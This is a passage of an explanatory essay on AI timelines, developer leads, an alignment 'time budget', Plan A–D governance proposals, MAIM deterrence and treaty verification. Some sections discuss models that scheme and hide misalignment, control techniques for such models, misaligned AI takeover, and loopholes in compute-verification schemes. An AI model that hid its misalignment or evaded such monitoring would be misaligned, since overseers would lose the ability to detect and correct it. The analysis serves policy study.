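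The nonprofit METR measures this as a time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. By May the best model had reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. The test can therefore no longer measure the fastest part of the trend, as Kokotajlo acknowledges.

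Another approach is to estimate how much AI already speeds up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and a programmer who writes code 12 times faster doesn't make the whole company 12 times faster.

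METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure the effect on a whole company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that a small team spent 11 weeks studying data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI.

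Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR acknowledged that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic than it is. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to.

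Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, because researchers learn little from ideas they can't test. Counting that compute separately brings AI's share below half. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli is concerned with the compute used to test ideas, not the compute used to produce the models.

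The result surprised people who follow this closely. Ryan Greenblatt, who has written much of the work on handoff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 (Zvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, goes furthest. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That condition is uncertain, because the evidence for compounding is about one year of data from one company. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in that conclusion.

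The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of past predictions) in April and May 2026. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

Some of the gap of more than twenty years exists because the forecasts are about different events. Kokotajlo's date is for the automation of AI research, while the panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most panelists have to agree that it exists. But this difference explains the whole gap only if AI still can't do the rest of professional work two decades after automating its own development, and Kokotajlo doesn't expect that. The panel also answered before METR's assessment came out, and the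 institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. 2050 is therefore a poor date to plan around, even though none of this shows that 2028 is right. A plan for 2028 would still be useful if AGI came late, but one for 2050 would be useless if it came early.

### How long the leads are

Public evidence suggests a lead time of months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so a capability stays exclusive to the companies that first develop it for roughly four months.

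The best evidence of how far apart the leading companies are is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches). He has an interest in making both the lead and the sacrifice look large, but even the lead he claims is shorter than the several years Soares asks for.

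Estimates of the American lead over China vary more. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project says it is nowhere near the many years he thinks safety requires. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rates the lead more highly than Amodei does. He thinks China would have particular trouble pushing the frontier much further by itself.

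One weakness of all these figures is that outsiders mostly compare released models. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released when METR reported on them. The real gap between two companies could be larger or smaller than the public one, depending on what each has not released.

The other weakness is that the lag measures how long ago the leader was at its rival's current level, which may not predict how long the rival will take to catch up. Suppose a rival is where the leader was four months ago. At the pace the leader had then, the rival would reach the leader's current position in four months, but if AI help has doubled that pace, it would need only two. A leader that stops to work on safety while everyone else's research accelerates would therefore have less time than its measured lead suggests.

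### A time budget

A simple formula shows how these quantities fit together. Let W be the alignment work that has to happen in sequence, in months at human speed, and s the factor by which AI help speeds it up. Let E be the months taken up by experiments that nobody can hurry, such as long training runs or watching how a system behaves over time. The calendar time needed is then

W/s + E

The time available is fL, where L is the lead and f is the share of it that the developer may spend. This share is below 1 because executives will not give up the whole lead, and because the AI systems that take over after a handoff need some of it themselves. The plan fits if

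W/s + E ≤ fL

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If W = 24, s = 4 and E = 3, the developer needs 24/4 + 3 = 9 months. With a lead of L = 4 months and f = 0.75, it has only 0.75 × 4 = 3 months, and it would need a 12-month lead to have 9. Doubling the speed-up to 8 cuts the time needed to 6 months, and doubling it again cuts it to 4.5. Even with an unlimited speed-up, the experiments would take 3 months, which is all the time the developer has.

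The value s = 4 is not a wild guess if the employees' polls are roughly right. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If effective labour grows 12-fold and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 12^0.55, or about 3.9 times. But the model describes capabilities research, and AI may help less with alignment, where results are harder to check. The model also has no fixed minimum like E, so enough extra labour can always make up for scarce compute. In the time budget, some waiting remains however many researchers the developer has. Whether that is true of alignment research affects the answer more than the exact value of s.

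Kokotajlo's own estimates imply a lot of such waiting. He thinks a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed would succeed in "a few years". At that speed, a decade of work would take about five weeks. So either he thinks the work amounts to centuries of human effort, or most of those few years go to steps that fast thinking does not shorten.

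His reasons suggest the latter, at least in part. A scheming system would hide its misalignment, so developers can't simply test, fix and test again. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design, and each safety measure may slow training. He offers no measurements, and when pressed on why three months would not be enough, he answers partly that most things take longer than that. But the case for a short alignment time has no better measurements behind it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Zvi fairly complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this.

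### How Plan C would spend a short lead

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much time political will can secure. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support from management. With f = 0.75, the nine months needed in the example above would just fit the shortest, one-year version of Plan B, but not Plan C, where even a nine-month lead would leave less than seven usable months.

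The *AI 2040* alignment roadmap is a detailed, four-phase version of Plan C, with a lead of one to twelve months. It assumes that the company's leaders will accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but remain biased towards going ahead.

The preparation phase is already under way. In this phase, AI systems are too weak to pose a major existential risk themselves or to transform safety research. It ends roughly when AI makes AI research labour three times as productive. That point may be close. In Greenblatt's model, a doubling of progress with unchanged compute corresponds to about 3.5 times as much effective labour, which would put Anthropic past the threshold by October 2026. If extra compute explains half of the acceleration, the labour multiplier is closer to two, which is below the threshold.

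In the second phase, the company keeps increasing capabilities. Its systems may now be scheming, and a scheming system could do real damage, so the company relies on control techniques meant to prevent harm even from misaligned systems. It also learns to get useful safety work out of the systems, such as developing the technology governments would need to verify an agreement.

During the pause that follows, the company stops increasing general capabilities and spends most of its lead making its systems trustworthy enough for a handoff. It saves the rest for the fourth phase, which begins at the handoff.

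The pause starts only when the systems have enough general ability to automate both AI research and the continuing safety work. The argument for waiting is that a month of pause is worth more when AI can do more of the research and researchers can study a system closer to the one they worry about. In terms of the budget, the company waits until s is high before it starts to use L. Waiting also brings the company closer to the danger, so the argument assumes that control techniques keep the risk fairly low up to that point. If they don't, the company may lose control of a system before it has used any of its lead.

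The roadmap therefore allows for exceptions. A company with a large lead can pause earlier and still have enough time later. A company that cannot keep control of its systems up to the planned stopping point has a reason to stop sooner, though the roadmap argues that accepting some risk of losing control at this stage is probably still better than having too little time for the handoff. It supports going beyond the stopping point only in special cases, such as when there is a trusted method for preventing scheming in more capable systems.

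According to the roadmap, misaligned AI may well take over even if a company does all this, and the time budget shows why. Plan C raises s as far as it can and protects a little of the lead for later, but it cannot change E, and it starts with an L that is probably too short.

### Attempts to gain time

If the lead is too short, developers can agree to slow down together, or a government can make them. A company that slows down alone pays for the extra time with its lead. When its rivals slow down by the same amount, the lead survives and everybody's deadline moves. For a common delay of D months, the budget becomes roughly

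W/s + E ≤ fL + D

and in the example D would have to be 6 months.

Anthropic's policy illustrates why companies want the others to act too. In February 2026 it adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

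This makes some sense for one company acting alone, because when L is close to zero, a pause gains almost no time before somebody else goes ahead. But if every developer followed the same rule, none of them would pause in a close race, which is when they most need to. Each company would also judge its own lead, and would have a strong financial reason to find it too small.

The policy also has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In the version in force since July 2026, a model meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. METR's doubt about whether the earlier pace was unusually slow matters because the policy compares current progress with the *fastest*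 sustained earlier rate.

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter known as "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatories when Zvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down together. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly as influencing when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

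Amodei went further in his 12 September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic unilaterally committed to doing so. He also proposed that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

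*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026). President Trump opposed the idea, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists his resistance among the main obstacles, along with the profit motive and competition at home and abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at the time, though OpenAI said it would wait until after 2026 while it worked on safety.

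Public agreement did not produce a common pace. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks later there were no new laws and no real enforcement. On 30 November Amodei published the second essay, which outlines possible legislation. One proposal is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the period.

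Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the rule as an experiment. It also moved the start of its next pretraining run, the long first stage of training, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The rule exempts alignment, security and other safety work, which is useful because safety researchers get the help of each new model before capability researchers do.

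The AI Futures Project has modelled how much time these measures would gain, and Lifland reports the medians. A 60-to-90-day wait, in force from January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing the pretraining run would gain only two or three days, since the rest of the company's research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this gain.

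These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, built by people who want a much longer slowdown. If they are right, the legal waiting period would meaningfully help a developer with a four-month lead. In the worked example, it would raise the available time from 3 months to between 5 and 8, which is still less than the 9 months needed.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. He assumes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

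Outsiders also have no good way to check such promises. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the pretraining run, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because its October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The embedded evaluators might eventually settle such questions, but Zvi reports that companies are withholding some of the access that "employee-like" suggests, to protect their trade secrets.

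### Whether delay would backfire

Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build it safely. Only the first reason concerns rivals, and Zvi asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it.

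A pause that binds only careful developers helps careless ones, at least at first, but how much depends on where their progress comes from. Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. The roadmap describes an extreme case in which a company's security is so bad that China advances mainly by using leaked models and methods. The leader could then slow down early and lose almost none of its lead, because its rival would have less to copy. The leader would therefore have more time than the size of its lead suggests.

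This argument has limits. A follower that depends on copying today may learn to do without it, and a Chinese developer with enough chips could continue from wherever the Americans stopped. The argument also doesn't cover American rivals with strong research of their own, which are the ones a company in Plan C is most likely to face. A law can bind those rivals, which is one reason the AI Futures Project now thinks it may be best to begin with domestic regulation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", because small companies can't absorb the fixed costs of compliance as big ones can. If he is right about the costs, a badly designed law would protect the leader's market position as well as its lead time.

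The other objection is that computing power accumulates during a delay. Developers keep building data centres, so if the agreement later collapses, they resume the race with far more hardware. Kokotajlo accepts this, and estimates that after a long slowdown they might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute, which would make progress faster than if nobody had slowed down. The AI Futures Project's ten-year plan for the United States and China includes ways to destroy the new hardware if the deal breaks down.

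For delays of weeks or months the objection is much weaker, because the stock of chips cannot grow a hundredfold in that time. What the developers restrict also matters. A company that stops training larger models can use its spare compute for safety experiments, which might shorten E as well as W. The danger comes from a long delay that ends suddenly with the alignment problem still unsolved.

Restrictions on compute also leave people free to look for better algorithms. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario worried that researchers would discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then no longer protect anyone, and any number of small groups could become rivals at once. Tadepalli's model suggests that finding such a method would be harder than it sounds, because researchers need compute to test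 their ideas, and he takes his findings as a reason to limit research compute in particular. Such a limit would slow the search but not end it, and it would have to apply in every country where the research could continue.

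## Agreements between states to slow or halt development

Soares wanted governments to stay out of the way of whichever developer was going to succeed. Many people who share his fears now want governments to take the lead, because a company that is a few months ahead probably can't finish the alignment work in that time and can't make its rivals wait. A national law can bind only domestic rivals.

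In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI's Technical Governance Team give rough estimates of how quickly others would catch up during a pause. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the current frontier. It is unclear how much longer these developers would need to reach superintelligence.

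Unlike companies, states can inspect chip factories, punish smugglers and impose sanctions. Other countries are more likely to tolerate this from a coalition of governments than from a private company with a powerful AI. But the United States and China don't trust each other, so an agreement between them needs verification, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Each government must be able to confirm that the other is complying, even if it assumes that the other would like to cheat.

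### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways in which the world could respond to advanced AI.

In **Off Switch and Halt**, countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. They may later use this off switch to halt frontier development worldwide until researchers can justify resuming it, which could take decades. The scenario requires that governments agree they may need to stop, and that dangerous AI development depends on chips that inspectors can find and monitor. The main difficulty is getting countries to implement it. Barnett and Scher concede that it isn't a complete strategy, since someone still has to use the time a halt provides.

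In the **US National Project**, the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development everywhere, much like a pivotal act carried out by a state. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for the project: keeping its lead over every other country, keeping the technology away from terrorists, avoiding war, overcoming possible hardware and software limits, avoiding building misaligned systems, turning its AI advantage into decisive power, and preventing its own leaders from seizing power. If the project had an independent 90% chance of meeting each challenge, an invented and rather generous figure, its chance of meeting all seven would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

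**Light-Touch** resembles the present, with private companies developing AI under little regulation. It needs no new institutions, but governments would have to stay uninvolved in a technology of growing military and economic importance, and Barnett and Scher don't expect them to. They also expect companies to release highly capable open models, which could help people make biological weapons. They are pessimistic about one proposed remedy, heavy investment in defensive technology ("defensive acceleration"), because biological weapons seem much easier to use than to defend against.

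In **Threat of Sabotage**, countries keep AI at a safe level by threatening to damage one another's projects. Each must be able to see what the others are building and interfere with it. The main difficulty is that these conditions may not last.

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four risks. "Bad lock-in" means that something harmful, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
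|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

They conclude that only the first scenario avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. This conclusion depends heavily on their view that AI disempowers humanity by default if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Someone who expects alignment to be manageable would lower the national project's first rating and might worry more about which country builds superintelligence first. They also seem to give the halt low ratings on the assumption that it works, and a halt that several countries secretly ignored would deserve higher ones.

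Building an "off switch", meaning the ability to halt AI development, is easier to defend than a halt itself. A government that doubts the danger may still want to be able to stop in case it is wrong, and monitoring AI chips would also help against terrorism.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the major AI powers already face the threat of sabotage from one another. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

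A state that rushes to build superintelligence before anyone else could lose control of it, which would endanger every country. If the state keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others, for instance by locating their nuclear submarines or building a missile defence that makes their nuclear weapons useless. Both outcomes are bad for its rivals, so they have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could secretly sabotage a training run with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. A state that expects such a response has little reason to make the attempt.

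Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but sabotage is only useful before the project succeeds. The rivals have to notice the project in time and then be able to stop it. If they notice with probability p and, having noticed, stop it with probability q, the project gets through with probability

1 − pq

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, that is 28%. These numbers are invented, but a government that wanted lasting dominance might accept such odds.

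To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states say clearly which actions would provoke which responses. They also propose that states build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one kills fewer people, and let rivals see some of what goes on inside them.

Deterrence would fail if training no longer required thousands of advanced chips in large, visible buildings, because rivals might then be unable to find or damage a project. It also depends on a level of security that few developers would deliberately aim for. Barnett and Scher point out that a project must be secure enough to keep its technology from terrorists, but open enough for rival states to see its progress and sabotage it.

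It may also be unclear when to strike. AI improves gradually, and a training run for a commercial model can look much like a bid for dominance. A rival may therefore start a war over an ordinary commercial model, or wait for certainty and act too late. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to risk a war to prevent it.

Even stable deterrence only slows development. It makes no one responsible for solving alignment, and every state still has a reason to push development as far as its rivals will tolerate. It could be a useful step towards an agreement, though, because governments that let inspectors into their data centres to avoid an attack would already have part of what they need to verify a treaty.

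### Plan A, step by step

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation written as a story. In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as the project expects they would in reality. AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the new administration then proposes a joint regulatory regime to China.

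In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, argues that China might accept an agreement for two reasons. Its government has similar fears about losing control of AI, and it is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

#### Declaring the hardware

The US and Chinese governments begin by taking joint control of the chip supply. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in places where one of the two governments has great influence. The factories sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries verify this.

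They then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a whole power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Sales records lead to most of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips, though nobody has tried such a search. The owners then move the chips that are found to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. This prevents either side from secretly doing a training run close in scale to those done openly.

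*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that physical inspections could start immediately if governments granted access. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Chips that report their own location would be a more advanced alternative.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Alexander says the technology for this would take one to two years to get ready. The think tank IFP recommends that the American government and industry build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre, and that government agencies fund research programmes on verification. A government that waited for a crisis to start this work would have to negotiate before the technology was ready.

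#### A temporary stop to training

Next, both countries stop training new models. In the story, the pause lasts about six months in 2029 and prevents either side from gaining an advantage during the negotiations. People can keep using existing models, so inspectors need a way to distinguish data centres that run models from those that train new ones.

One method relies on how much data the two activities move around. A rack of chips that answers users' questions mostly receives and sends text. When many racks train a model together, they must keep sending one another updates to its parameters. Inspectors could remove the fast network between racks and limit what each rack can send over the remaining one. For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, a full update contains 10¹² bytes. At 10 megabytes per second, sending it takes

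10¹² / 10⁷ = 10⁵ seconds

or a little over a day. Ordinary training needs to do this far more often.

The limit has a loophole, because some newer methods compress the updates heavily and send them rarely. A rough calculation suggests that these methods could reduce the slowdown to about tenfold. Inspectors could close part of the loophole by regularly wiping each rack's memory so that no partly trained model survives, but an early test by Amodo Design took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Inspectors could also record a data centre's traffic and recompute a random sample to check that it came from an approved model. If the inspecting country controls the computer that runs this check, it may learn its rival's secrets. The estimate of one to two years assumes that engineers can solve such problems fairly quickly.

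#### Total research transparency

Training resumes under a rule that nearly all AI research must be public, including algorithms, code and experiments. Model weights (the trained parameters) and some of the data stay secret. The publication rule is meant to stop companies and governments from secretly developing dangerous methods or building hidden loyalties into their systems.

It also changes what companies gain from racing. Many current models reason in written text, which developers can monitor for signs of bad intentions. A model that reasoned in numbers no human can read might be more efficient but harder to oversee, and today each company has an incentive to develop one before its competitors do. If competitors could copy the method immediately, that incentive would mostly disappear. The two governments could also ban the method and let companies make up for the lost efficiency with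 more computing power.

The obvious cost is that secret projects can copy the research too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, estimates how much of all progress would leak. It assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from the computing power that goes into training, which a thief can obtain only by stealing the weights. If a is the share of algorithmic progress that leaks and w the share of weights, the total is

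0.5a + 0.5w

Under total transparency, a is 67% and w is 10%, so about 38% of progress leaks. If researchers worked inside sealed data centres and sent out almost nothing, only 7% would leak, but the public would learn practically nothing relevant to safety. The co-author prefers total transparency, despite the larger leak, because regulators will have to make difficult technical decisions and need outsiders to find their mistakes.

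These percentages are personal guesses, but they show that the plan needs data centres that can share research while protecting model weights, even from a foreign intelligence service trying to steal them. Companies would also lose much of their incentive to do safety research, since competitors could use the results for free. The co-author proposes large public subsidies to make up for this.

#### Broad diffusion

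Both countries then raise the permitted level of capability at the same rate, and companies make the resulting AI systems available worldwide. Other countries follow the rules in return for access, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. This arrangement keeps any one company or government from getting far ahead and gives countries something to lose if they leave. Companies still don't publish the weights of frontier models, because secret projects could build on them and users could remove their safeguards.

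AI progress speeds up in the early 2030s and pauses mid-decade, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Enormous numbers of these systems then work on alignment. Their developers don't fully trust them and keep them in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Safety during this period depends on control methods still working at that level of capability. If the alignment research has succeeded by around 2040, people then hand some important powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, to aligned systems.

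In the time budget, the agreement adds years of delay (D) and raises the speed-up from AI help (s), because it allows better AI researchers during the delay. The co-author argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than the amount of relevant safety work done in it. Research on weak systems may not apply to stronger ones, so five well-used years could reduce the risk more than ten years with AI held at a low capability level.

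#### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A lets companies build many more data centres because hardware is easier to guard than algorithms and safer methods may need more hardware. To keep that hardware out of a new race if the agreement collapses, the plan puts each country's new data centres where that country could not defend them against the other, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada.

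If the deal breaks down, each side is supposed to destroy its own data centres before the other can seize them. Both then fall back on an agreed smaller reserve that reflects the balance of power before the deal. Data centres in safer places would be easier to defend, so the two sides might fight over them, or one side might keep its own.

The data centres' owners would need a self-destruct system that works even during an attack, and the host countries would have to accept the data centres. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they are put there because Canada is an easy target. Zvi doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the problem as long as Canada gains enough economically.

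### A full halt

Nearly everything in Plan A after the temporary stop assumes that more capable AI will help to solve alignment. MIRI rejects this assumption and wants the stop to continue. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for such a stop, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using current AI.

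The treaty sorts training runs by the total number of calculations they use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. The ban is strict enough to prohibit training some existing models again, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴.

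Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they need

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years, to reach the upper limit. They would reach the lower one in 18 days. A single small cluster could therefore do a run that requires approval without getting it, but not a forbidden one within any reasonable time.

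Algorithms improve every year, so a fixed limit on FLOP allows more and more capable models. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of their projects, so the treaty would keep some of the threat that MAIM relies on.

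Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and investors would lose money. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that further progress in AI could make it less effective.

#### When a halt would be better

The AI Futures Project calls a full halt Plan S. It recommends Plan S to people who think an agreement would be stable and that more capable AI would either do little for safety or be too dangerous to use. It recommends Plan A to those who think the agreement might collapse and that better AI can help safely in the meantime. It describes Plan S as a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

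A co-author's estimate is that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of lasting t years would be

0.5^(t/10)

which gives 50% after ten years and only 12.5% after thirty. A halt that needs decades would then usually end before researchers were ready. The assumption of a constant risk may be too pessimistic, because an agreement that has survived for twenty years may be unusually stable. The precedents vary a lot. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by Alexander's count.

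*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a great future after ten well-executed years of Plan A, 50% after ten years of simple limits on computing power, and 20% without a slowdown. The 95% figure assumes good execution, so it isn't the chance of success for a government that decides to try the plan. The same post puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on track to, at around 20%. If that risk and the 50% risk of a breakdown were independent, a deal would have a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of avoiding both for ten years. The world might still survive either failure, but the 95% figure doesn't settle how Plan A compares with a halt.

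### Secret research and secret chips

Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. The commenter on Plan A who feared a very efficient algorithm wants legal penalties for sharing new insights about AI. The AI Futures Project replies that the plan already slows algorithmic research and steers companies towards larger training runs instead. It also thinks restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

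Secrecy also would not stop the governments themselves from using a discovery. If American and Chinese officials both worked inside the laboratories, as the commenter suggests, both governments would learn of a very efficient algorithm, and each could run it without telling the other. Secrecy could still stop terrorists and small companies from using it. MIRI's ban is meant to prevent the discovery itself, but interviews are a much weaker check than counting chips. An agreement may therefore work only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. Astral Codex Ten expects this limit to become a pressing problem within a few decades and uses it as an argument against going too slowly.

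A covert project would use the chips that inspectors missed. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. Alexander reports a calculation that even if China hid 1.5%, it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The hidden chips would also wear out, perhaps after about five years, and the project would have to replace them secretly.

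How much of a threat a hidden stock of chips poses depends on what everyone else is doing. Under Plan A, open projects keep growing while the hidden stock stays small. Under a long halt, the same stock could become a real advantage because nobody else would be training better models. But the growth allowed under Plan A makes inspection harder. If the total stock of chips grows tenfold, inspectors must account for a larger percentage of it to keep the hidden amount below the same absolute limit.

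### Leftover computing power

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that a collapsed deal could leave the world worse off than no deal, because the accumulated hardware (the "dry tinder") would make the intelligence explosion much faster.

How much the extra hardware matters depends on the danger without an agreement. If an intelligence explosion would cause extinction with 99% probability anyway, making it faster can't add much risk. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the extra hardware could cause the explosion that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Plan A therefore makes most sense to people who are already very worried, and a moderately worried government has better reasons to hesitate.

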